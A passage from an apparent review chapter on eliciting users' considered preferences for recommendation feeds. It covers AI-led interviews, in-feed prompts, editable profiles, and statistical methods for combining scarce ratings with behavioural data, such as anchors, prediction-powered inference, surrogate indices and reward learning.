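That answer is vague and rather flattering, so the interviewer asks what she opened the app for on Monday evening and which clip she was most pleased to have seen. She mentions the recipe and then the clip about locks, which she liked because she could picture the mechanism afterwards. People probably find it harder to idealise one recent evening than their habits in general.

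The interviewer then raises a conflict between her words and her behaviour. She said she wants to learn things, but she spent forty minutes watching arguments in car parks. The interviewer asks what she was hoping for as she kept watching. This is more neutral than asking why she wastes her time on them, which would invite an apology, or offering to remove them, which would invite a yes. She says that she was tired and wanted to laugh, that the first argument was funny, and that the others only made her tense. Her behaviour partly reflected a real wish for comedy, which she had left out when she described herself as someone who wants to learn.

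The interviewer asks what she would like to see but never does, and she says mending clothes. The interviewer then sums up her preferences as cooking, mending, how things work, some comedy, no arguments, and bed by ten. She corrects this, saying that on weeknights she has no use for recipes that take more than 40 minutes, and that bed by ten matters only before a working day. The AI turns the corrected summary into a rubric, a written set of rules for scoring new items.

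| Score | Content |
|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | Recipes under 40 minutes; how everyday objects work; mending clothes |
| 0.5–0.7 | Short comedy in which nobody is humiliated; longer recipes at weekends |
| 0.1–0.4 | Other food content, such as restaurant reviews |
| 0 | Real quarrels between strangers |

Under a separate rule, the feed suggests stopping at ten on nights before a working day. A language model scores each new video from its description and the rubric. A recipe for a lentil curry that takes 25 minutes might get 0.9. A comedian's sketch about two drivers fighting over a parking space might get 0.6, although a filter on the words "car park" would have removed it.

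The format is adapted from one that Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) used in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. They apply their rules in two passes, first discarding posts that are irrelevant or that the user has ruled out, then scoring the rest. When they tried to do both in one pass, posts on a topic the user had ruled out could still score well by meeting the user's other wishes.

### How well language models interview

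Li and colleagues ran one of the first careful tests, using GPT-4 as the interviewer. They describe the aim as minimising

α × effort + β × disagreement

where effort is what the user puts into explaining herself, disagreement is how far the model's predictions differ from her own judgements, and α and β set how much each matters. They held the time fixed at five minutes and compared the predictions.

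Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: choosing online articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some of them open questions and others yes-or-no questions, and gave the rest invented cases to judge. Participants then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 separately predicted their answers. The score was the probability GPT-4 had given to the participant's actual answer, so a prediction of 80% "yes" scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

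The main comparison group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Asking people questions did better than these paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also counted speed of learning. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three tasks, though the result for the task about stealing bread could be due to chance. For articles, open questions also did clearly better than having people label real examples for the same five minutes. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

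One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The participant had not thought of .edu addresses when writing the rule. This is a reason to ask people about concrete cases during an interview, and to treat their general statements as provisional.

However, an interview might do better than a paragraph written without guidance only because it reminds people what to mention, in which case good instructions would work just as well. Popowski and colleagues tested this with 400 people who designed feeds of Bluesky posts. Everyone first described the feed they wanted. Then an AI interviewed about half of them on the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The others wrote a second description, with instructions covering much the same points. Finally, each person compared two unlabelled feeds, one built from their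 first description and the other from their interview or second description.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| From written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The questioning itself seems to help, though nearly three in ten interviewees preferred the feed from their own first attempt. Interviewees liked 56% of the posts in the second feed and 50% in the first, and disliked 22% in the second and 28% in the first. Often the improvement came from a single question. One person had asked for news of "my community", and the interviewer found out that this meant northeast Ohio. Another had asked for sports and received mostly soccer until the interviewer asked which leagues.

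The most common complaint was that the new feed was too narrow. One participant called it "extremely repetitive". Another, who had asked for Star Wars posts both times, got fewer of them after the interview, apparently because too few of the Star Wars posts in the 20,000-post database also met the participant's other preferences. The interviewer had asked people to mark each preference as mild, ordinary or essential, but this did not fully solve the problem. It would probably help if an interviewer could check which posts are available and tell users when their rules exclude nearly all of them.

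Interviews also made people harder to please. Those interviewed rated even their first feed lower than the other group did, perhaps because they had a clearer idea of what they wanted. A platform that compared average ratings before and after introducing interviews could therefore conclude that its feed had become worse even if it had improved.

Neither feed in this experiment was an ordinary engagement-ranked feed, and people rated the posts in the same sitting. The result shows that interviews help people describe what they like on sight. Retrospective ratings would be needed to show whether they are also glad, days later, to have read those posts.

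#### Leading questions

The interviewer's examples help people who can't think what to say, but they can also suggest the answers. In the Bluesky study, for example, the interviewer asked how sharp the "snark" should be and offered three levels. Someone who had never thought about snark might pick the middle one, and the rubric would then contain a preference that the question had created. The interviewer sometimes said that having no preference was fine, which should reduce this effect.

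A developer could measure how much examples influence users' answers by randomly assigning different examples to different users. If the answers follow the examples, they are weak evidence of what the users themselves think. Li and colleagues found that people questioned by GPT-4 judged the test cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. This is mildly reassuring about five-minute interviews, but it is little evidence about an interviewer that talks to someone for months and could change her values.

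Developers can also test interviewers on simulated people. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes 30 simulated participants for each of three topics, one of which is weight management. Their behavioural traits are matched to survey answers from the relevant population. Such tests are cheap, but Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people well when judging articles and email addresses, but not when judging the theft of bread. Simulations may therefore be least reliable for questions that depend heavily on values.

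### What two hours of conversation predict

In a larger study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The AI asked about their life stories and views on society, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then completed a long survey of attitudes, a personality test and five games played for real money. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) and asked it to answer as that person would.

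| Basis for predicting survey answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, because people's own answers aren't fully consistent. Using the interview instead of demographic facts closes nearly half of the gap to that ceiling. But demographic facts are a poor baseline, barely better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Other survey answers are a fairer baseline, and they do just as well as the interview and are much quicker to collect. Interviews still add something, because the two together do better than either alone. Interviews were more informative about people's work, background and well-being,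 while surveys were more informative about their attitudes.

In the money games, neither interviews nor demographic facts helped predict people's choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with interviews, 0.27 with demographic facts, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. This fits the familiar worry that people describe an ideal self, and it is a reason to keep behavioural data alongside interviews in a preference model. It doesn't show that what people said was false, since someone can sincerely value generosity and still keep the money.

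Two hours is also more than most users would give a video app. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about three-quarters of the gain over demographic facts remained. A real 24-minute interview might do better, because the interviewer could choose the most useful questions, or worse, because it would cover fewer subjects than a random sample of a long conversation.

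*InterviewSim* (2026) builds simulated people from interviews already in the public domain, which avoids the expense of new ones. Few users of a feed have given public interviews, so a platform would still have to interview its users.

### Prompts inside the feed

Interviews take people away from what they were doing, and the answers go out of date. The browser extension Compass instead asks small questions while people watch YouTube Shorts. A user types the name of something she wants to see more of or avoid, and a language model expands it into a short rubric. Compass compares the rubric with descriptions of upcoming videos. If it is unclear whether a video matches, Compass asks her whether she wants more like it and revises the rubric based on her answer. It can also suggest a new rule when she dislikes a video, and it periodically summarises what she has been watching.

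Compass then changes the feed. When fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something she wants, it finds matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab to signal her interest to YouTube's recommender. If that takes too long, Compass itself inserts matching videos into the feed. It also removes videos that match something she wants to avoid.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, who each agreed to up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used the full system, and the other seven used a version without prompts or continuous adjustment. That version steered the feed once when a user added a preference. To steer it again, the user had to visit a separate page and press a button.

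| | Compass | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching a wanted subject | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on them | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Share of videos matching an unwanted subject | 6.5% | 19.0% |

The first three differences are statistically significant despite the small groups, but the last could be due to chance. One person in the comparison group forgot the system existed, which suggests that people easily overlook a separate settings page.

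Most of the refinements were very small. Of the 92 that Compass users made, 76 were marking a video as a good or bad example, which the comparison version seems not to have offered. Without these, Compass users made an average of 2 refinements each, compared with 0.14 for users of the other version. The ratio is still large, but it is based on only 16 refinements in Compass and one in the comparison version.

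The figures for wanted content need more caution, because users' stated preferences define success. A video counted as wanted if a classifier matched it to a subject the user had entered. If a user entered "gaming", gaming videos would raise the score even if the user regretted watching all of them. The classifier also used much the same measure of similarity that Compass used to choose videos, so Compass was partly selecting videos by the measure used to evaluate it. When participants labelled a sample of videos themselves, about 79% of the classifier's matches were correct, and it found 59% of the true matches.

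The study can't show how much of the improvement came from reflection. Compass steered YouTube in the background about 21 times per person, compared with 6 times in the other group, and Barua and colleagues attribute much of the difference in content to this. An extension that steered as often, but without any questions to users, might have done nearly as well. Compass users reported more control over their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not significant.

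Most people's preferences were about subjects such as football, cooking or low-quality AI videos. People seldom mentioned how long or how compulsively they watched, even though Compass offered an overview of their habits. Questions inside a feed tend to direct attention to whatever is on the screen. Our user would probably have told Compass to avoid car-park arguments, but might never have mentioned her bedtime.

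### Requests in plain language and editable profiles

Users can also state a wish without being asked. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a typed request to the usual ranking sum:

score = usual score + w × v

Here v is how well an item fits the request, and w is the weight the platform gives to requests. In the earlier example, the clip about locks scored 0.125 and ranked below a political jibe that scored 0.178. Suppose the user asks for clear explanations of how things work, and v is 0.9 for the clip and 0.1 for the jibe. With w = 0.1, the totals are 0.215 and 0.188, so the clip now ranks higher, as it would with any weight above about 0.07.

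Asking a large language model to judge every item for every request would cost too much. Carroll and colleagues instead used a large model to judge a sample of films against 220,000 simulated requests, then trained a small model to reproduce its judgements. The small model converts requests and films into lists of numbers and compares them. The platform can compute the lists for the films in advance, so a new request needs only one new list. The small model can therefore affect which items become candidates, as well as their final order.

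In one study, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating website, each spent eight minutes using genre and decade filters and eight minutes using the filters with typed requests. Adding requests raised their sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7, both on seven-point scales. They marked 16% of the suggested films as interesting with requests and 14% with filters alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Filters are a reasonable baseline because Letterboxd already has them, but the participants were film enthusiasts doing a particular task. One deliberately kept her request vague because, she said, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want".

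A platform can also write a description of a user and let her correct it. In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for eight weeks on the film site MovieLens. A language model turned each person's ratings into short summaries of what they liked, disliked and had recently enjoyed. People kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about their likes, but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about their dislikes.

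According to one summary, the user did not favour films with Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore. The user removed the first two names. The low ratings showed that the user disliked some films, but the model had inferred the wrong reason. Another participant explained that some of their ratings were for films they had watched with other people. Such a correction can change what a preference model infers from many ratings at once.

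People who edited their summaries went on to view and rate more films than those who didn't. Sun and colleagues adjusted for earlier activity, but people chose whether to edit and there was no control group, so those who edited may have been keener users to begin with. The edits did not affect the site's recommendations, so better recommendations can't explain the difference.

#### Who uses the controls

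Of the 1,775 active users who could edit their summaries, 216 (about 12%) did so at least once, despite a pop-up announcement and a prominent button on a site for people who like rating films. Cunningham and colleagues report that usage of ordinary controls is often low too. When people do use controls, the results agree well with surveys and measures of quality.

Better controls will help the people who already use them, but a platform has to approach users itself to learn about the rest. It could pay a random sample of users to be interviewed, as with surveys. For everyone else, it could draft a profile from their behaviour and ask them to confirm or correct it one line at a time.

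### Choosing the moment and the interval

Compass users swiped past 72% of the 506 short prompts they saw. They gave a usable answer to 34% of prompts about uncertain matches, but to only 9% of those about matches Compass was already confident of. The second kind of prompt was less conspicuous, which may explain part of the gap. Asking about uncertain matches is also more informative. The answers to those prompts split 19 to 16, so Compass could not have predicted them, whereas confirming an existing prediction adds little information.

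Longer questions about goals should be asked outside the feed, probably at a calm moment the next day, with the log at hand to remind our user what happened. Late at night, she may say whatever gets her back to the videos. Straight after a session she regrets, she may swear off comedy altogether, but she would not stand by that on Saturday. The interviewer should also ask about an evening that went well, or the rubric will consist mostly of prohibitions.

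Willingness is a bigger obstacle to interviewing people regularly than time. Someone who uses an app for 30 minutes a day spends about 2,700 minutes on it in three months, so a ten-minute interview is worth the time if it improves more than 0.4% of those minutes. To keep users willing, it helps if the conversation is pleasant and they soon see its effects. In the Bluesky study, average frustration with the interview was 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 20, though several people complained about how slowly the AI replied.

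A sensible schedule might be one interview at the start, a short review after two or three weeks, and then an interview every few months. The early review matters because people notice what they forgot to say once they see the results. On MovieLens, rewriting peaked in the second week and then declined. After the early review, it is better to time interviews by events than by a fixed schedule. A new job may change when someone wants to stop watching, and a run of low retrospective ratings for items the rubric scores highly suggests that the rubric is out of date or was wrong from the start.

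A user may give different answers in two interviews without having changed her mind. Park and colleagues' participants answered about one survey question in five differently after only two weeks, and much of that must be hesitation or carelessness. Replacing the old rubric each time would make the feed follow these fluctuations. The interviewer could show her both answers and ask which she stands by, or whether each is right in different circumstances. For example, she may have wanted ambitious recipes in December and quick ones in February because she was on holiday in December.

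## Combining scarce and plentiful data into one preference model

After a year, the video app might hold a log of 40,000 clips shown to our user, about eight retrospective ratings and a few pages of interview notes. The log is complete but biased, the ratings cover about one clip in 5,000, and the interview notes contain no scores for particular clips. The preference model has to use all three to predict how strongly she would endorse each of hundreds of new candidates every time she opens the app.

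### One hidden quantity, several signals

A measurement model treats endorsement as a hidden quantity that influences everything the platform records. In its simplest form, each signal is

signal = loading × endorsement + bias + noise

The loading is how strongly the signal responds to endorsement. Noise is random error, which averages out as data accumulate. Bias is systematic error, which remains however much data is collected and can differ between kinds of content. Watch time probably has a small loading and, for the car-park arguments, a large bias. A rating given three days later should have a larger loading, with some bias from embarrassment or faulty memory.

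We can't work out these numbers from behaviour alone. Suppose endorsement runs from 0 to 1 and our user watches 80% of the average car-park clip. With a loading of 0.5, her endorsement is 0.8 if the bias is 0.4, but 0.2 if the bias is 0.7. Likes would add a second equation, but also a second unknown loading and bias. A statistical program can find a factor that makes watch time, likes and comments rise and fall together, but that factor may be how gripping the clips are.

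More data can make this worse. Suppose a developer has 10,000 behavioural records with a random error of 1 each and eight ratings with a random error of 0.5 each. The standard rule weights each source's average by one over its variance, which gives behaviour a weight of 10,000 and the ratings a weight of 32, so the ratings hardly count. If the developer allows for a bias in behaviour of around 0.3 in either direction, behaviour's weight falls to about 11, and the ratings supply three-quarters of the estimate. The developer has to estimate the size of that bias by comparing behaviour with a more trustworthy source.

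### Anchoring the scale

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call such a trusted signal an anchor. They studied Twitter notifications and treated each one as either valued or not valued by the recipient. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one anchor can help interpret other signals. Suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and never on the rest. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they replied to, they didn't value 10% of those. If they press it on 0.8% of the ones they clicked, they didn't value 40% of those. A reply is therefore better evidence of value than a click, and nobody has to choose the weights by hand.

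The real model used three days of data from millions of users. It started from an even chance that a notification was valued, which rose to 65% after a click, 77% after the user watched a video and 93% after a reply. It also learned from combinations of behaviours, which a weighted sum of separate behaviours can't represent. A long stay in the app raised the chance to 91% if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only to 64% if the user had clicked it inside the app. In the second case the user was already there, so the long stay may have had nothing to do with the notification.

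The method can give wrong estimates when one behaviour leads to another. People often click a notification to see what it is before deciding that they want fewer like it. In the invented example, suppose that clicking doubles the chance of pressing the button on an unwanted notification, to 4%. If 40% of clicked notifications are unwanted, users will press the button on 1.6% of them, and the simple calculation will wrongly give 80% as the share that are unwanted. Milli and colleagues found this problem in a version of their model that left out the link from clicking to the button. It put the value of a clicked notification at 32%, so a click counted as evidence against value.

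They checked whether the results looked sensible, but didn't compare them with what users said in surveys. The 93% for replies may be too high, because some people reply in anger, and an angry person who enjoys arguing has no reason to press "See less often". Pressing the button is also an immediate reaction, so a retrospective rating of a randomly chosen item is a better anchor for endorsement. Any bias that remains in those ratings will pass into the preference model, because nothing else in the model can be used to detect it.

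### Training a predictor of ratings

After choosing an anchor, the developer trains a model to predict later ratings from data that exist for every item, such as behaviour, topic, length and time of day. The developer can build this model on top of an existing recommender. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that takes the main system's predictions, such as those for likes and watch time, as inputs. Meta asks users in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and uses their answers to train the model to combine those predictions.

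A harder design is to train one large model on behaviour and survey answers together, because the answers are so scarce that they can have little effect on the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of these, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

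The method gives the questionnaire answers a small, separate set of parameters that behavioural data cannot change. The main model takes the output of these parameters as an extra input. A further training term pushes the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. Both the main model and the separate parameters keep learning as new answers arrive. In tests on two sections of the app, a satisfying video came top of the list 48% and 51% of the time, compared with 47% and 48% for the best earlier method. Removing the separate parameters reduced performance more than removing any other component.

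Both companies ask about a video while the user is watching or right afterwards, so their models predict immediate ratings. The same designs would work with retrospective ratings, though there would be fewer ratings to learn from. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it collects no answers about videos that people skip immediately.

### Correcting the predictions

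A predictor can be useful for ranking and still be wrong on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to correct it with a small random sample of real ratings, without assuming anything about how the predictor works:

corrected average = average prediction for all items + average of (rating − prediction) for rated items

Suppose a rating is 1 if the user is glad she chose the item and 0 if not. Predicted endorsement averages 0.70 over all items. On 100 rated items, the predictions average 0.72 and the ratings 0.55, so the predictions are too high by 0.17 on average. The corrected average for all items is 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53. This is a little below 0.55 because the rated items had slightly higher predictions than items overall. With 100 ratings the margin of error is roughly 0.10 either way, so the difference between 0.53 and 0.55 is unimportant,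 but 0.70 is clearly too high.

A corrected average is useful for comparing two versions of a feed, but it doesn't improve the ranking within one, since subtracting 0.17 from every item leaves the order unchanged. To improve the ranking, the developer needs to know which kinds of items have the largest errors. Suppose 40 of the rated items were arguments between strangers, with an average prediction of 0.75, and users endorsed only 12 of them, or 0.30. The other 60 had an average prediction of 0.70, and users endorsed 43, or about 0.72. Nearly all of the error comes from the arguments. Correcting the two groups separately lowers the average for arguments from 0.75 to 0.30 and puts them below everything else. Finer groups need more data, because the margin of error for a group with ten ratings is about 0.3.

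If ratings are scarce, the developer may want to use the same ones for training and for correction. Doing so directly would make the model's errors look too small, because a model fits its training data better than new data. Zrnic and Candès (2023) avoid this in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* by dividing the ratings into parts. For each part, they train a model on the others and measure its errors on that part. This gives more precise results than setting aside some ratings only for training.

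The correction also fails if the people who answer differ from those who don't. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) estimated this difference for customer-service conversations by using a language model to infer satisfaction from the transcripts. The model's estimates averaged 3.62 for the 537 sessions with a returned survey and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one. A company that corrected its predictions with the surveyed sessions alone would have greatly overestimated its customers' satisfaction. Meta weights its survey responses to reduce this problem.

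### How much predictions can add

When predictions are poor, using them at full strength can make the corrected average less precise than the ratings alone. The remedy is to multiply every prediction in the formula by a weight λ. With λ = 0 the example gives 0.55, the plain average of the ratings, and with λ = 1 it gives 0.53. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ gives an estimate with no systematic error, even if the predictions are biased. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose λ automatically.

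There is a limit to what this can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between predictions and ratings. With unlimited predictions and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (1 − ρ²) × variance from the ratings alone

so the predictions remove at most a share ρ² of it.

| Correlation ρ | Variance removed, at most | What 100 ratings are then worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 ratings |
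| 0.41 | 17% | 120 ratings |
| 0.7 | 49% | 196 ratings |

The first row shows the typical correlation that one platform reported at the 2024 workshop. With that correlation, a million predictions add as much precision as four extra ratings, so a developer who wants a more precise average would do better to get more people to answer.

Prediction seems to have improved since then. Meta reports that its survey model classified 71.5% of answers correctly, compared with 59.5% for its previous rule. When the model predicted that a user would find a video interesting, it was right 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3%. It identified 66.1% of the videos that users did find interesting, up from 45.4%. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.41 between the model's yes-or-no predictions and people's answers, compared with 0.14 for the old rule. The comparison with 0.2 is loose, because the questions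 and platforms may differ and a yes-or-no prediction discards information.

Results for films were similar over a longer delay. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compares predictions with 551 ratings that MovieLens members later gave to films. The site's own predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with these ratings. A simple baseline that combined each member's usual rating with each film's usual rating had a correlation of 0.41.

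These correlations overstate how well the predictions rank films for one person. Because some members rate more generously than others, each member's average rating alone reached a correlation of 0.31, even though it can't be used to predict which of two films someone will prefer. When a member later rated two films differently, MovieLens had predicted the right order 56% of the time, with a margin of error that includes 50%. A developer should therefore test a preference model on pairs of items that the same user has rated.

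### Finding what is missing

Some errors persist because the model lacks the information that would explain them. Our user may endorse a knife-skills lesson at nine in the evening and regret it at half past ten. Without her bedtime as an input, these ratings look like noise. Interviews are most valuable for finding such features, and each one can help explain many ratings. Once she has mentioned her bedtime, the developer can add "minutes past bedtime on a working night" to the model's inputs. The score a clip gets from her interview rubric can be another input.

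The model should then learn from the ratings how much weight to give these inputs. If the rubric scores sewing videos 0.9 for her but she keeps rating them poorly, the model should learn to discount what she said about sewing. A new feature that several interviewees mention, such as whether anyone in a clip is humiliated, may also improve predictions for users who were never interviewed.

The developer can choose the next rating questions by looking for clips on which the data sources disagree. If the user watched a clip twice but it scores 0.1 on her rubric, it is worth asking her about, since her answer will show which source is wrong. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) looks for such cases in short-video ranking by having the model estimate its own uncertainty, then comparing those estimates with the gap between behaviour and questionnaire answers.

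Asking mainly about clips on which the sources disagree produces an unrepresentative sample. If the platform asks about disputed clips four times as often as others, each answer about a disputed clip should count a quarter as much in any average. The platform should also keep asking about some clips chosen at random, because the sources may all agree and be wrong.

The random ratings also show when the model is going out of date. If the predictor's average error was 0.02 in spring and is 0.15 in autumn, something has changed, perhaps the users, the content or the interface. Milli and colleagues give the example of Twitter starting to play videos automatically, after which watching a video was presumably weaker evidence that a user valued it. With 100 new ratings a month, the platform will notice an average shift of 0.15 fairly quickly. It could take years to notice a change in one user who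 gives eight ratings a year, so a short interview is a faster way to detect it.

### Diagnosing moreish content

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform can also use a small number of survey answers to find out how far to trust its behavioural data. It can survey people after their sessions and plot how much they got out of each session against its length.

Their Theorem 5.1 describes the shape of that curve in terms of the four numbers in their model: the span q, the moreishness p, the value v of an item the user wants, and the value W of her alternative.

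- If q is greater than p, utility eventually rises with session length, and it rises at every length if v is more than twice W.
- If p is greater than q, utility eventually falls with session length, and it falls at every length if v is less than twice W.
- If they are equal, utility rises with length only if v is more than twice W.

A session can be long because she kept wanting more or because items kept hooking her. In very long sessions, the more persistent of the two causes accounts for most of the length. With b = q/p, the expected utility of a session of t items is

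v × [t × bᵗ/(bᵗ − 1) − 1/(b − 1)] − W × t

where the part in square brackets is the number of items she actually wanted. The table uses the earlier values of W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8.

| Items in session | Utility when p = 0.5 | Utility when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 35.0 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 55.0 | −5.7 |

A curve like the one on the right, which rises and then falls, indicates content that is valuable but hard to stop watching. The platform should then give less weight to watch time, or help people stop. Drawing the curve takes far fewer answers than scoring individual videos would.

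The test depends on people reporting the total value of a session, but because of duration neglect, they may report something closer to its average quality. In the middle column, utility per item drops from 2.0 to 1.3 between sessions of one item and five, so a platform could wrongly conclude that its content was too moreish. The platform should also compare sessions from the same user. Otherwise, keen users, whose sessions are both long and good, could hide a fall in utility per item among everyone else.

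A more direct method is to ask people how much they had wanted to watch. If a user wanted 5 items and watched 14, then 9 were unwanted. In the model, the expected number of unwanted items is p/(1 − p), so p is about 0.9. Minimising unwanted use would be a poor goal, however, because a user who avoids the app altogether has none.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

When an outcome takes too long to appear, a developer can use a surrogate, which is an early measurement that stands in for it. Economists often combine several surrogates into a surrogate index, a prediction of the late outcome fitted to old data that includes both the surrogates and the outcome. To evaluate a new feature, a developer runs a short experiment, computes the index for each user and compares the groups.

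Suppose an assistant's developer wants to know whether a new style of letter helps more tenants recover their deposits. Within a day, the developer knows only whether a tenant sent the letter. In the old data, half of the tenants sent their letter. Of those, 60% recovered the deposit, compared with 40% of those who didn't send it, so the overall rate was 50%. The new style is more forceful, and 70% of tenants send it. The index therefore predicts a recovery rate of 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%.

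This prediction relies on the surrogacy assumption that the change affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Here, the new style would have to affect the outcome only by making tenants more likely to send the letter. If the forceful tone also annoys landlords, so that only 50% of senders succeed, the true success rate is 47%. The index then predicts an improvement when the new style actually lowers the success rate, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Measuring the letter's tone as well would help, but the developer would have to think of doing so.

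*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) lists a second assumption, comparability, which requires the early measurements and the outcome to be related in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. A change in tenancy law could violate this assumption. Hidden causes are another problem. If tenants with strong cases are more likely both to send a letter and to win, persuading others to send one will achieve less than the old data suggest. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes lead to overestimates of long-term effects.

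Companies face this problem constantly, because they care about results over quarters or years but most of their experiments last a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. At Netflix, for example, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the same outcome measured early. For endorsement, that would mean using ratings after three days to predict ratings after three months.

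Changes to the quality or relevance of content are among the cases where early and late effects are more likely to have opposite signs. When Facebook stopped sending less relevant notifications, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. Participants also doubted that media platforms could ever remove the hidden causes that link early and late engagement. They preferred to learn surrogates from past long-running experiments, but this requires at least as many experiments as the index has early measurements, and few companies have enough.

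Even experiments can mislead if each effect is small. If one group happens to contain slightly keener users, its early and late measurements will both be higher. Across many experiments, early and late effects will therefore appear linked even if none of the changes did anything. One solution is to split the users in each experiment randomly into two halves, estimate the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other, and see how these estimates are related across experiments. The change being tested is the same in both halves, but their chance errors are independent.

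Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. For a preference model, this could mean keeping a small random group of users on an older version for six months and asking both them and users of the newer version throughout whether they are glad of the time they spent.

### Learning from several kinds of feedback

Besides giving ratings, a user may say which of two evenings was better, correct a feed by replacing an item, or demonstrate what she wants by choosing for herself. Reward learning uses such feedback to infer a hidden reward function, which here would measure endorsement. Each kind of feedback has its own formula connecting it to the reward, and the developer looks for the reward function that best explains all the feedback together.

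*PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with comparisons of whole histories. It uses the same formula as for an assistant's answers, but replaces an answer's score with the total reward of all the steps in a history. After enough comparisons, the model can estimate how much each recommendation contributed, even though nobody rated them individually. A person or a program can make the comparisons. In *PrefRec*, histories in which the user becomes more active are preferred, so the aim is long-term engagement. If users compared their own evenings instead, the same mathematics would estimate endorsement, and one comparison would cover a whole rabbit hole.

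*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can rule out more candidate reward functions than demonstrations or corrections can, which is a theoretical reason to favour them. A demonstration shows only that the chosen course was at least as good as others from the same starting point, and a correction compares two courses from one starting point. A comparison can involve any two courses, even if they start from different points. For example, only a comparison can reveal whether our user is happier with an evening of cooking lessons or a Sunday morning of comedy. The proof assumes that users can make as many comparisons as necessary without mistakes, which no real user could do.

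Experiments on mixing feedback types mostly simulate the feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), expert programs each restart a task from a saved point and try to do better than the original attempt. If the best new attempt does better, it becomes a demonstration, and the pair of attempts becomes a correction. This produces different kinds of feedback about the same situations. But these corrections are always improvements, whereas a tired user may replace a good lesson with something worse. Such simulations can test whether the learning method works, but they can't measure how biased each kind of human feedback is.

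### Borrowing from other users

With eight ratings a year, our user can't support a model of her own, so the platform has to borrow from other people. A standard way to do this is to take a weighted average:

estimate = w × her own average + (1 − w) × the average of similar users, with w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings she has given for some kind of content, and k is the variance of one person's ratings divided by the variance between people's averages. If one person's ratings of comedy have a standard deviation of about 0.5 and people's averages have a standard deviation of about 0.2, then k = 0.25/0.04 = 6.25. With no ratings, the estimate for her is that of similar users. With eight, her own average gets 56% of the weight, and with 100 it gets 94%.

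People differ both in what they like and in what their behaviour says about it. An hour of watching may be good evidence of endorsement for someone with no wish to cut down, but very weak evidence for someone who keeps breaking her own time limits. A model that gives everyone the same loading for watch time will be wrong about both. Cunningham and colleagues report that the accuracy of survey predictions varies between users and between topics, such as cats and politics, and that platforms may need to collect extra answers where accuracy is poor. The most active users also produce most of the data, so "similar users" will tend to mean heavy users unless the developer corrects for this.

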